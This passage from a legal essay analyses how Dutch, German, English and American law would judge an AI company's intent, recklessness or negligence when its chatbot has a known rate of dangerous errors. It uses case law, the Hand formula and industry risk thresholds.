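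The Colorado Supreme Court reversed and held that a risk can be substantial at well below 50%. A court has to weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its magnitude. In the court's example, someone points a revolver with a single bullet at another person's head and pulls the trigger. The risk of death is substantial even though the chance is no more than one in six. Conversely, a fairly high probability of a very minor harm is probably not a substantial risk. Even a very large risk can be justified. A surgeon whose operation has a 75% chance of killing the patient isn't reckless if the patient would certainly die without it.

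The court ruled only that there was enough evidence for a trial. The jury later convicted the skier of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the reckless manshlaughter the prosecution had charged (Vout 2002, *People v. Hall*). He received 90 days in jail and three years' probation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. *Hall* is therefore good authority on what "substantial" means, but it isn't an example of a jury finding recklessness when the risk was low.

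The court also warned against describing conduct too generally. Installing a heater is normally safe, but wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit creates a serious risk of fire. The linesman's attackers made this mistake in their defence by citing a figure of 1 in 11,400, which covered unarmed assaults of every kind, when the question was how often people die after several attackers kick them in the head. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on an average error rate. Suppose the medication chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 conversation out of 5,000 overall, but in 1 out of 40 when parents ask about doses for infants. If the firm knows this and lets parents use the chatbot anyway, a court should use the second figure when an infant is injured.

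| Case | Estimated risk | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch linesman case (2013) | 1 in 11,400 on the defence's figures, which the court refused to use | Death | Considerable chance and intent found |
| Dutch HIV case (2003 and 2005) | About 1 in 500 for the act at issue | Infection, charged first as attempted killing and then as attempted serious injury | Considerable chance not shown |
| German HIV case (1988) | About 1% or less per contact | Infection | Intent to injure found, but not intent to kill |
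| Revolver example in *Hall* | 1 in 6 | Death | Substantial risk |
| *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946) | "At least sixty per cent" over three pulls | Death | Second-degree murder |
| Surgeon example in *Hall* | 75% | Death of a patient who would otherwise certainly die | Not reckless |
| *People v. Hall* (2000) | No figure; well below 50% can be enough | Death | Trial for reckless manslaughter; convicted only of criminally negligent homicide |
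| Dutch dog case (2018) | No figure | Fatal injury to a dog | Considerable chance and intent found |

The legal outcomes don't follow the size of the risk. Creating a 75% chance of death can be lawful, even though creating a 1 in 6 chance can be reckless. The German and Dutch courts also reached opposite results on similar facts and odds.

### The same odds of a death and of a wrong refund

The Dutch test and the *Model Penal Code* differ most on whether a graver harm lowers the chance required. Suppose one company runs a dosing tool that it knows has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a patient each time a doctor uses it. Another company runs a shop's chatbot that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of underpaying a customer by $50 each time it pays a refund.

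Under the Dutch test, a court would probably find no considerable chance of either harm in ordinary circumstances, because each company's risk is half the one in the 2005 HIV case. Neither company would then have acted with conditional intent, even if its managers had accepted the result. The death could still lead to a conviction for negligence. *AI and criminal law*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Law & More, says that prosecutions over automated systems usually rest on negligence and that negligently causing death carries up to two years in prison.

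The *Model Penal Code* treats the two companies differently. A court that followed *Hall* could treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of death as substantial, because the harm is so grave. Whether the company was reckless would then depend on what the tool was for. If it saved a pharmacist two minutes of checking, a jury might well find that ignoring the risk was a gross deviation from proper conduct. If it gave dying patients their only chance of treatment, the company would be in the same position as the surgeon. The other company's refund error costs the average customer five cents. A sensible court would not call that a substantial risk, and probably would not do so even if the chatbot got one refund in three wrong.

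There is a good argument for the Dutch approach. Intent is supposed to describe a person's attitude towards a result, and a result doesn't become more intended because it is worse. If a smaller chance were enough for graver harms, intent would be easiest to establish for the most serious crimes. The gravity of the harm would also count twice, once in deciding whether there was intent and again in sentencing.

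But people normally take graver harms seriously at lower odds. Ignoring a 1 in 500 chance of giving another person HIV shows a disregard that ignoring the same chance of a parking fine does not. A test based only on the odds does not account for this difference. The advocate general in the dog case had himself once suggested asking whether the chance was "unacceptable", which would have brought Dutch law closer to the American approach.

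The two rules conflict less than the example suggests, because they define different levels of fault. The Dutch test sets the minimum for intent, while the *Model Penal Code*'s test sets the minimum for recklessness, which usually carries a lighter sentence. It makes sense to require a higher probability of harm for the more serious finding. Even so, an AI company that knowingly takes a small risk of a very grave harm will usually face at most a negligence charge in the Netherlands, whereas the same conduct could amount to recklessness in many American states.

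It is also doubtful that Dutch judges ignore the gravity of the harm. The linesman's attackers could point to a far lower statistical chance of harm than the man with HIV could, but they still lost. De Jong reads the 2018 ruling as allowing the minimum chance to vary with the circumstances and the type of offence, while Nan reads it as keeping the minimum the same for every offence. The kind of conduct probably matters too. Rozemond (2021) notes that deliberately injecting someone with infected blood can be attempted serious injury. One explanation is that a person who does this usually means to infect, and a person who aims at a result needs no minimum chance of achieving it. A company that sells a chatbot is more like the man in the HIV case, who wanted something else and took a risk in pursuing it.

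Law & More rightly advise companies that the evidence in a Dutch AI case will include who approved deployment and "who accepted a known error rate". But after the HIV rulings, accepting a known error rate is not enough to establish intent if the rate is low. A company that measured a rate of 1 in 1,000 has a better defence on this point than one that never tested its system and has to argue from general experience that errors were unlikely.

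### How lay people and judges draw the line

American jurors often have to apply these distinctions, and experiments suggest that they find some much harder than others. In *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), Shen and colleagues gave people short stories in which a character caused harm, varying the character's state of mind and the severity of the harm. Some participants chose a punishment, and others sorted the stories into the *Model Penal Code*'s categories. They could tell purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct apart fairly reliably, even without the Code's definitions, but they did not reliably distinguish knowing conduct from reckless conduct.

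This is the distinction that depends most directly on probability. If jurors confuse the two levels, a company that foresaw a moderate risk might be convicted as though it had been sure of the harm, or the reverse.

Vilares and colleagues (2017) looked for the same distinction in the brain by scanning 40 people as they decided whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. In some rounds the participants knew that the suitcase held contraband, and in others they knew only that it might. A machine-learning program could predict from the scans which situation a person was in, though its success depended on the size of the risk and on how much the person knew about it. So there seems to be a real psychological difference between certainty and risk, even if people have trouble recognising it in others. But the study compared certainty with uncertainty, and neither experiment tried to find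 the smallest risk that people would regard as substantial.

Professional judges aren't consistent either. De Jong reviews a book by Alwin van Dijk, a Dutch legal scholar who built a database of 827 published rulings on intent in traffic cases. Van Dijk found that, on similar facts, courts convicted some defendants of intentional killing and acquitted others, and that the Supreme Court usually let both outcomes stand. He also found that practising lawyers, many of them judges, disagreed widely about how large a considerable chance has to be. He proposed a minimum probability of 50% for every offence. De Jong thinks that is rather high and worries that any fixed percentage would be too rigid, but concedes that a number would make the courts' findings easier to challenge.

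### How much of a number the cases give

The law comes closest to setting a numerical threshold for knowledge and oblique intent, which require near certainty. That certainty can be conditional. Ashton cites a 1993 definition by the Law Commission, England's law reform body, under which a person intends a side effect if they know it would ordinarily follow if their plan succeeded. Someone who plants a bomb on an aircraft for the insurance money would intend the passengers' deaths even if the bomb had only a 50% chance of going off.

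Under the Dutch form of dolus eventualis, a chance of about 1 in 500 was too small in ordinary circumstances, but the Dutch Supreme Court has never required the harm to be more likely than not. Anything in between is open to argument. De Jong mentions 10% as an example of a possible minimum, but no court has adopted it. The American cases set no minimum for recklessness about a death. A chance of 1 in 6 is plainly enough when the act is worthless, and much smaller risks could be enough under *Hall*.

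Experts and judges also produced these figures after the event. The man in the Dutch case knew he could infect someone, but there is no sign that he knew the odds were 1 in 500. An AI company may have the figure for its system in a report before launch. It then can't easily say that it misjudged the risk, although the same report may show that the risk was too small to count.

On the figures for the medication chatbot, the risk of serious injury in one conversation is 2,000 times smaller than the risk that was too low to meet the Dutch test. To prove intent, a Dutch prosecutor would have to show that the firm knew of a much higher risk to some group, such as infants, or persuade the court to add up the risk across conversations.

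## Is a company that knows someone will be hurt across millions of uses acting intentionally?

A serious injury that is very unlikely in any one conversation can become almost certain across millions of them. If N is the number of conversations and p is the chance that any one of them ends in serious injury, the expected number of serious injuries is Np. For the medication chatbot, N is 10 million a month and p is one in a million, so Np is 10 a month. The chance that a whole month passes without a serious injury is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to e^(−Np). With Np at 10, that is about 0.005%, so an injury-free month should happen about once in 1,800 years. The chance of at least one serious injury is about 28% after a day and 99% after two weeks.

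This calculation assumes that the firm's test measured the rate correctly and that the injuries occur independently. The test found only four failures in 20,000 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be a quarter of the measured one. At that rate, the firm would have an 8% chance of one month without an injury, but less than a 0.1% chance of three such months in a row. If most injuries came from an occasional faulty update, months without injuries would be more common, though the long-run average number of injuries would stay the same.

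If a Dutch court added up the risk this way, the chance of injury would be far above any threshold it might set, and the case would depend on whether the managers accepted the injuries. Adding up the risk matters more in American tort law, where substantial certainty is enough for intent. The older Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ayres and Balkin quote on this rule, gives the example of a man who throws a bomb into an office to kill one person, knowing that a stenographer is also there. Under the rule, he intends her injury too. Read literally, the rule also covers a firm that knows its chatbot will injure about ten people next month and leaves it running.

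### How comment e blocks the step

Comment e to section 1 of the current Restatement prevents that reading by limiting substantial certainty to cases where the actor knows that the conduct will harm a particular victim, or someone within a small class of potential victims in a localized area. It adds that the test becomes less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the period longer and the causal sequence more complex. The chatbot's users could be anywhere, the injuries occur over months, and each one depends on a patient believing a bad answer and acting on it.

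Mathematically, the comment's requirement can be met only if the risk to each person is high. The table gives the risk per person at which the chance of at least one injury reaches 99%, again assuming injuries are independent.

| People exposed | Risk to each person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% |
| 10 million | About 1 in 2.2 million |

In every row, the actor is equally sure that somebody will be hurt. Under comment e, that knowledge counts as intent near the top of the table but not at the bottom. The comment gives no figure for a "small" class, so the middle rows are open to argument.

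A federal court in Maryland had already reasoned this way in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997). A lorry driver who didn't smoke shared a cab with a colleague who did. He developed lung cancer and sued the cigarette maker for battery, an intentional tort. The court rejected the claim because the company didn't know that smoke would reach any particular non-smoker, even if it knew that smoke would reach some.

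The Washington Supreme Court took a different view of dispersed harm in *Bradley v. American Smelting* (1985). A copper smelter sent particles of arsenic and cadmium up a tall chimney, and some landed on an island about four miles away. The court held that the company had the intent needed for trespass, even though the chimney spread the particles thinly, because the company had to know that they would come down on "someone, somewhere". An injured patient's lawyer would cite this case, but it differs from the chatbot's. Particles from a chimney always come down, whereas almost all conversations with the chatbot end harmlessly. The case also concerned contaminated land rather than an injured person, and the court required proof of actual and substantial damage before the owners could recover.

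### Simons on statistical knowledge

Kenneth Simons justifies the limit more fully in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He also co-wrote a 2014 draft of the Restatement's volume on intentional torts to persons, according to UCI Law's *Kenneth W. Simons*.

He starts by noting that law and ordinary morality treat knowingly causing harm as much worse than causing it negligently. The owner of a construction company who plans a bridge or a high-rise may know from experience that some workers will be seriously hurt or killed, even with extensive safety precautions. The maker of a widely used product knows that some customers will be injured, even if the design is reasonable and the warnings are adequate. Yet hardly anyone would put either of them in the same class as a knowing killer.

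Simons solves the puzzle by distinguishing individualized knowledge from statistical knowledge. A foreman who orders a worker onto a beam he knows is about to give way has individualized knowledge. The company's owner has only statistical knowledge, because his near certainty that an accident will happen comes from adding up small risks across many tasks and workers. Under Simons's principle, individualized knowledge of a harm makes a person especially culpable, but merely statistical knowledge ordinarily does not.

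Repetition makes harm more certain without making any single act harder to justify. If a builder is justified in exposing workers to the risk that remains after precautions on one floor, building the fortieth doesn't put him in a different moral category, even though a serious accident may be almost inevitable by then.

The way the law defines fault gives a reason not to treat certainty built up from many small risks as knowledge. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, but the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge has no such condition, and neither does intent in tort. If that certainty counted as knowledge, a builder would start out as a knowing wrongdoer even when the risks were justified, and would need a separate defence.

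The principle doesn't make the builder's conduct acceptable. If he leaves out guard rails to save money, he may be negligent or reckless, and his accident forecasts would be evidence against him. Individualized knowledge also doesn't require knowing the victims' identities. A man who throws a grenade into a full lift has it, even if he has never met the passengers. Cases in between are difficult because risks can be more or less concentrated, and the principle doesn't specify when statistical knowledge becomes individualized.

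### Vaccines, roads and the size of the firm

Road builders are like Simons's construction company. An authority that opens a long motorway can forecast deaths on it with some confidence, but that doesn't make its engineers killers. Vaccines are a closer match for the chatbot because the risk to each person is so small. The World Health Organization estimates that the oral polio vaccine paralyses roughly 1 child in 2.7 million at the first dose. At that rate, giving 100 million children a first dose would paralyse about 37 of them. Any rule that makes the chatbot firm an intentional wrongdoer purely because it can predict the number of people harmed would do the same to the vaccine's makers.

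Adding up the risk across all uses also makes fault depend on a company's size. Suppose a small firm runs an identical chatbot, with the same tests and the same filter, but has only 10,000 conversations a month. Its chance of injuring anyone in a given month is 1%, and it would take about 38 years for the chance of at least one injury to reach 99%. Both firms impose the same risk on each user, but only the large one would count as acting intentionally. The large firm could also try to avoid that finding by dividing its users among 1,000 subsidiaries, each as small as its rival, but about ten people a month would still be hurt.

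Whether an injury is substantially certain also depends on the period chosen. The large firm has a 28% chance of injuring someone on any given day, which falls well short of substantial certainty, but over a month it is practically certain to injure someone. A finding of intent shouldn't depend on whether the managers review the chatbot daily or monthly.

These are good objections to calling the large firm's conduct intentional, but they don't show that scale is irrelevant to fault. "Equal care" is ambiguous when a precaution has a fixed cost. If a better filter costs $50,000 a month and prevents every injury, the large firm would pay $5,000 for each injury it avoids and the small firm would pay $5 million. A court could reasonably find that only the large firm was careless not to use it. If the large firm's managers knew all this, their refusal might also meet the Restatement's test for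 recklessness, which requires that the burden of the precaution be slight relative to the risk. The firm's ten expected injuries are therefore relevant to fault, even though they don't establish intent.

### One decision, and victims without names

Simons's argument treats a large activity as a series of small ones. The patient's lawyer will reply that the firm's managers make one decision, to release the chatbot to everyone, and don't approve each conversation separately. That decision results in about ten injuries a month. In *Malone*, the Russian poker case, the court counted three pulls of the trigger together to reach its figure of 60%, so it would be strange to let the firm divide a single decision into 10 million parts.

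This argument is right that managers deciding on a release should consider everything that will follow from it. But the builder also makes one decision to put up the tower, and a government makes one decision to vaccinate a country's children. The single decision explains why the firm can't dismiss the injuries as a series of one-in-a-million accidents, though it doesn't distinguish the firm from people who impose similar risks for good reasons.

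The other argument is that a patient whom the chatbot injures is hurt just as badly if nobody could have named her in advance. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, observed in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968) that people will send money to save a named child who needs an operation, but barely react to a tax cut that will cause a few preventable deaths in hospitals. If this is only a quirk of sympathy, the law should not copy it.

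Philosophers have argued about this within contractualism, the view that an act is right only if one can justify it to each person it affects. Sophia Reibetanz, in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), held that if we know a policy will harm someone, that person's complaint should be based on the full harm, even though we don't yet know who it will be. On that view, if a firm knows its system will seriously injure ten of its millions of users, it must justify its decision to ten people with serious injuries, rather than to millions of people with tiny risks.

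Johann Frick defended the opposite view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if everyone gets the second vaccine, but beforehand it is plausibly the better choice for each child. If we count the deaths at full weight, as Reibetanz proposes, we would have to choose the first vaccine, because dying is grounds for a stronger complaint than having a paralysed leg. Every parent would then have to accept a vaccine that they think is worse for their own child.

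Frick's reply is convincing about the vaccine, but it depends on the gamble being in each child's interest. The chatbot firm can use it only if its users can expect to be better off with the chatbot than without it. That isn't true of someone who already has a pharmacist to ask and gets a worse answer from the chatbot. The reply can also justify only the choice of a risky policy. It isn't a reason to treat an injury as less serious because it fell on a stranger.

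The victims' anonymity alone can't rule out intent. Suppose a poisoner puts a lethal dose into each of 10 bottles of painkillers, out of 10 million on sale across a country, to bring down the maker's share price. Each buyer faces a risk of one in a million, the same as in one conversation with the chatbot. The buyers are anonymous and scattered, and he may not care whether any of them dies. A literal reading of comment e would imply that he lacks intent, which is absurd. A better way to distinguish him from the chatbot firm is that his knowledge is individualized in every way except the names, because he knows that 10 particular bottles will kill whoever takes the pills. The firm's knowledge is only statistical, since it knows of no particular conversation that will cause harm.

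In civil cases, the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin favour would avoid most of this dispute. A court would ask only whether the firm took reasonable care, including by testing the chatbot, filtering its output and updating it as problems appear. Applying their presumption about foreseeable consequences to the chatbot itself could make a known kind of error intentional, regardless of how concentrated the risk was. But they judge the humans involved by a standard of reasonableness, so the presumption probably wouldn't make the firm an intentional wrongdoer.

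### When the class becomes small

American courts often apply the substantial-certainty test in workplace injury cases, because in many states an injured employee can sue outside the workers' compensation scheme only if the employer committed an intentional wrong. In *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002), a worker's hand was caught in a rolling mill. The employer had kept the mill's safety guard tied up for years, releasing it only when government inspectors came. There had been near misses but no earlier injury of this kind. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the employer knew an injury was substantially certain. Only the few people who worked at that machine were at risk.

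An AI company can be in a similar position. Suppose it supplies a dosing tool to one hospital and learns that, on the infants' ward, the tool reads weights in pounds as kilograms, so every dose is 2.2 times the right amount. The ward treats 30 infants a month, nurses follow the tool, and such an overdose injures one infant in five. The company should expect six injuries in a month, with about a 0.1% chance of none. It still leaves the tool running until the next scheduled update, a month away. The victims belong to a small class in one building, the period is short, and the causal chain is simple. A court that follows comment e could find intent, even if the managers sincerely hoped that the nurses would notice the error.

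That finding would expose the company to punitive damages, and it could lose its insurance cover and the protection of its contract with the hospital. The company could not defend itself by citing its average error rate across all hospitals, or by arguing that the fault had looked like a harmless statistic before anyone traced it to the ward.

Users whom a company has flagged as suicidal are a harder case. They can still form a large class, since OpenAI's 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning implies more than a million people. A list of particular accounts can identify a much smaller class. Suppose the medication chatbot's firm flags 40 users in a week who have asked for a fatal dose, and knows that the chatbot gives one to a third of them. If one in ten of those who get an answer acts on it, the chance of at least one death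 is about 74%, which is high but short of substantial certainty. The users are also scattered, and each death would depend on the user's own decision, which makes the causal sequence less direct than on the hospital ward.

The firm could have a defence to a claim that it intended a death, but its defence to a claim of recklessness would be much weaker, because it already knows which accounts to block. Each flagged user faces a 1 in 30 chance of dying, about 33,000 times the average risk of serious injury per conversation.

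## When is a known failure rate a justified risk?

Leaving the 40 flagged accounts open looks reckless largely because blocking them would cost the medication chatbot's firm almost nothing. Recklessness requires a risk that is both known and unjustified. A firm that has measured its system's failure rate can hardly deny that it knew of the risk, so it will usually argue that the risk was worth taking.

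### The Hand formula

The best-known test of whether a risk was worth taking comes from an American court case. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke away from a pier in New York harbour and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured its hull. The barge sank. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. If he had been aboard, he could have found the damage and called over two tugs whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat.

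Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand put no figures into the formula and held only that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours.

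Precautions rarely remove a risk completely. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, therefore reads P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury. Suppose a filter would prevent 8 of the chatbot's 10 serious injuries a month, and a court values each injury at $100,000. The filter would prevent 8 × 12 × $100,000, or $9.6 million, of harm a year.

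| Yearly cost of the filter | Savings divided by cost | Leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | 0.8 | Not negligent under the formula |
| $2 million | 4.8 | Negligent |
| $50,000 | 192 | Negligent, and probably reckless |

The last row applies the Restatement (Third)'s test for recklessness, which compares the burden of a precaution with the risk it would reduce. The previous Restatement required a risk substantially greater than negligence requires. Henderson and Twerski, commenting on a 1999 draft, preferred the newer test because it covers people who know they could easily remove a danger but don't. But they doubted that taking a small risk should be called "reckless", even when the person knows it is pointless, and suggested requiring the risk to be "significant". For example, a firm with one thousandth of the chatbot's users and a $50 filter would have the same ratio of 192, but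 would expect only one serious injury in about eight years.

The answer also depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to an injury. If one serious injury in ten is fatal and a court values a death at $10 million, the filter prevents more than $100 million in harm a year, and even the $12 million version would be required. A firm that picks a low figure for L can make almost any omission look reasonable.

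### Who pays and who profits

The formula gives a dollar of the firm's costs the same weight as a dollar of a patient's injuries. If the firm installs the $2 million filter and no further precaution is worth its price, two people a month will still suffer serious injuries, at a cost of $2.4 million a year. The firm has taken reasonable care, so it owes them nothing in negligence. Yet the harm exceeds the gain if the chatbot adds only $1 million a year in value for the firm and its users together. Judges generally examine how carefully someone carried on an activity, so a court would seldom consider whether the chatbot was worth running at all.

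Weil objects that the law in effect subsidises risky activity this way. Weil would make people who cause harm bear more of the cost to outsiders, even when they took care, but would keep Hand's test for harm between parties who chose to deal with each other. A patient who consults the chatbot would therefore still have to prove negligence. An infant whose parents follow its advice would have a better claim to compensation, because the infant never chose to deal with the firm.

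A firm also fails to collect many of the benefits it creates. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main form of liability for general-purpose AI models, partly because it takes more account of benefits to people other than the developer. A precaution can destroy some of those benefits. In an example from Perry (2024), slowing a bus costs $50 and makes pedestrians $500 safer, but the passengers are medical staff and their delay costs the hospital's patients $480. Under the traditional test, which leaves out the $480, the driver is negligent for not slowing down, although slowing down does more harm than good. A filter can also destroy benefits. If the $2 million version blocked good answers that would have prevented seven injuries a month, its true cost would be $10.4 million a year, more than it saves.

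Total costs and benefits also don't show how unevenly the risk falls. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Emad Atiq proposes comparing individuals before adding anything up, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden from the precaution and the person who faces the greatest expected loss without it. One of Atiq's examples is a suit against Scripto, which sold lighters without child-proofing. Child-proofing would have cost $50 million and saved $200 million to $270 million, so the ordinary formula, which compares totals, already favoured the plaintiff. The plaintiff also showed that each buyer would have paid only cents more, while a household with children faced an expected loss many times larger. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury could find negligence.

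For the chatbot, this comparison can change the result. The $12 million filter costs 10 cents per conversation and saves 8 cents on average, so it fails the ordinary test. But parents asking about infant doses get a dangerous answer 1 time in 40, so each of those conversations has an expected loss of $12.50. The filter would prevent about $10 of that loss, so the firm should at least run it on questions about infants.

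Some judges have refused to consider the burden of precautions. In *Bolton v. Stone*, an English case that Weil discusses, a cricket ball hit a woman outside her home. Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there. He still ruled for the defendants because he thought the risk was extremely small. American courts also have some freedom to depart from the Hand formula. Simons (2001), in *The Hand Formula in the Draft "Restatement (Third) of Torts"*, notes that the Restatement lists likelihood, severity and burden only as the primary factors, which other considerations can supplement or partly override.

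### Permitted risk

German lawyers approach the same problem through the doctrine of permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). The law allows driving, even though everyone knows it will kill people, because society wants the mobility. Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, explains that the doctrine limits the duty of care, so victims have to tolerate the minimal risk that remains after everyone has taken proper precautions. On a widely held German view, a person who stays within a permitted risk commits no wrong, even if they foresee the harm and accept it. This is why a vaccine maker that can forecast the number of injuries and has accepted them doesn't act with dolus eventualis in any legally relevant way.

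The permission has strict conditions. Kızılırmak argues that it never covers unnecessary or easily avoidable risks, and that whoever benefits from it must reduce the remaining danger as far as possible. According to Sachoulidou, victims have to tolerate the remaining risk only as long as the developer keeps up with the state of the art, which may require monitoring the system after sale. If a cheap filter becomes available six months after the chatbot's release, the firm can't rely on its absence at launch.

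German statutes set two standards for failures that have no known remedy. Where a statute refers to the "state of the technology", an operator has done enough by using the best methods available. The "state of the science" is a stricter standard, which German law applies to nuclear power and the release of genetically modified organisms. Under it, an operator can't go ahead if scientists have found no way to make the activity safe enough. If nobody knows how to reduce a model's jailbreak rate, its developer could release the model under the more lenient standard but might have to hold it back under the stricter one. No general rule determines which standard applies to AI. Kızılırmak would keep the permitted area narrow until people have more experience of how AI systems fail.

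### Better than what?

Whether a failure rate looks acceptable depends on what it is compared with. AI companies usually prefer to compare their systems with people. Waymo found that its driverless cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). In a study that Microsoft AI published in *Science* and described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

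These figures are strong evidence that using such systems can be justified. Replacing a worse alternative reduces total harm, even though the deployer knows the new system will hurt some people. But the system has to be compared with what would otherwise happen, and a patient might otherwise have seen a generalist, a specialist or nobody. Waymo's figure counts injuries on real roads, but Microsoft's measures harm less directly. It counts correct diagnoses in simulated cases, and a wrong diagnosis may do anything from no harm to killing the patient.

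Suppose pharmacists answering the same 10 million questions would cause 25 serious injuries a month, while the chatbot causes 10. Releasing the chatbot prevents 15 injuries a month and is easy to defend. Leaving out the $50,000 filter is a separate decision, and it causes 8 injuries a month that the firm could have prevented for about $520 each. The pharmacists' record is irrelevant to that decision, because the firm can release the chatbot with the filter.

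Kızılırmak reaches the same conclusion about a self-driving bus that fails to recognise a child getting off and shuts the door on the child's hand. Fewer road accidents overall would not make that injury a permitted risk. Regulators also look at specific defects. According to Fortune, California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

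The burden of a precaution includes the harm people suffer while waiting for it, so the comparison with humans matters again when a fix takes a long time. If the filter takes six months and the firm holds the chatbot back until it is ready, pharmacists will cause 150 serious injuries in the meantime, while the unfiltered chatbot would cause 60. On those figures, the firm should release the chatbot and add the filter later, unless it can block the most dangerous questions right away.

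Comparison with the previous model is less useful, because a bad model can look like progress if the old one was terrible. But if the new model is more dangerous in some respect, the firm can keep the old one running for the affected users as an inexpensive precaution.

In negligence cases, the most important comparison is usually with the best available safeguard. Doing what competitors did has never been a complete defence, though most developers will raise it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. The court found a breach of duty, even though going without a receiver was common practice, because one was cheap compared with the cargo at stake. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies the same rule to an AI industry that lags behind acceptable precautions, but wouldn't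 expect a reasonable developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few people have tried in practice.

Choi also considers judging AI developers by customary practice, as courts judge doctors, because practitioners disagree about methods and the field changes quickly. This would give developers more room to experiment. It would also let a small group of competing companies set the standard for one another, and that standard would not require a safeguard that none of them had adopted unless its absence was obviously unacceptable.

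### Tolerances in other fields

Some safety regulators set numerical limits on the risks they will accept. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, as is one above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. It regarded a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), English courts have taken this to mean that a precaution is compulsory unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This is more demanding than Hand's formula, which would not require a $12 million filter that saves $9.6 million. The English test would require it, since the cost is hardly *grossly* disproportionate.

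If one serious injury in ten is fatal, a person who uses the chatbot once a month has a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 830,000, just above the broadly acceptable level. A parent who asks about infant doses once a month exposes the child to a risk of about 1 in 6,700, which is over the limit for the public. British law doesn't apply these limits to chatbots, but by these standards the same product can pose a nearly negligible risk to one group and an intolerable risk to another.

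Aviation has a much lower limit. Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic system failure is acceptable only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or lower. The rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Regulators don't apply the numerical limit to software errors, because nobody can estimate their rate well enough. Instead, they rely on standards for how engineers write, document and check the code. AI developers have the same problem. If a system gave no dangerous answers in 20,000 test conversations, its developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 6,700.

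In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies define how much risk is acceptable and use that to decide which model capabilities should trigger stronger safeguards. They advise against basing decisions mainly on risk estimates yet, because they consider the estimates too unreliable. The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very advanced AI before they build it. The Guardian reported in May 2025 that he was following the example of Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway reaction at slightly less than one in three million.

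### Developers who expect a possible catastrophe

Some heads of AI companies have given far higher figures. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At an Axios event in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. All three companies have kept building more powerful models.

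Critics consider this plain recklessness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. The Colorado court in *Hall* thought a 1 in 6 chance of killing one person was substantial, and the speaker here gives a higher chance of a much worse outcome. Most of the people at risk haven't agreed to it and won't receive most of the profits. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offence to recklessly place others in danger of death, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to wait for the catastrophe.

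But an executive's estimate of how AI may affect the world over many years is not the failure rate of the company's next model. "Really badly" might also fall well short of extinction. If P is the difference a precaution makes, as Weil says, the relevant figure is how much the danger would fall if this company stopped. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. If that is true, its withdrawal would leave the risk unchanged or even raise it.

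This is a serious argument, but it has to be almost exactly right. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 25% if the company continues and 24.9% if it stops. That difference amounts to eight million expected deaths. The company needs good evidence that its own contribution to the risk is zero or negative, and it has an obvious financial reason to believe so. Every competitor can make the same argument. If four companies each continue because stopping alone would achieve nothing, together they create a danger that none of them admits to causing. Courts don't generally excuse a person for doing harm just because someone else would have done it anyway.

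The *Model Penal Code* allows a defence to people who choose the lesser of two evils. But anyone who recklessly helped create the situation that forced the choice cannot use that defence for offences that require only recklessness. A company whose own releases sped up the race would have trouble relying on it.

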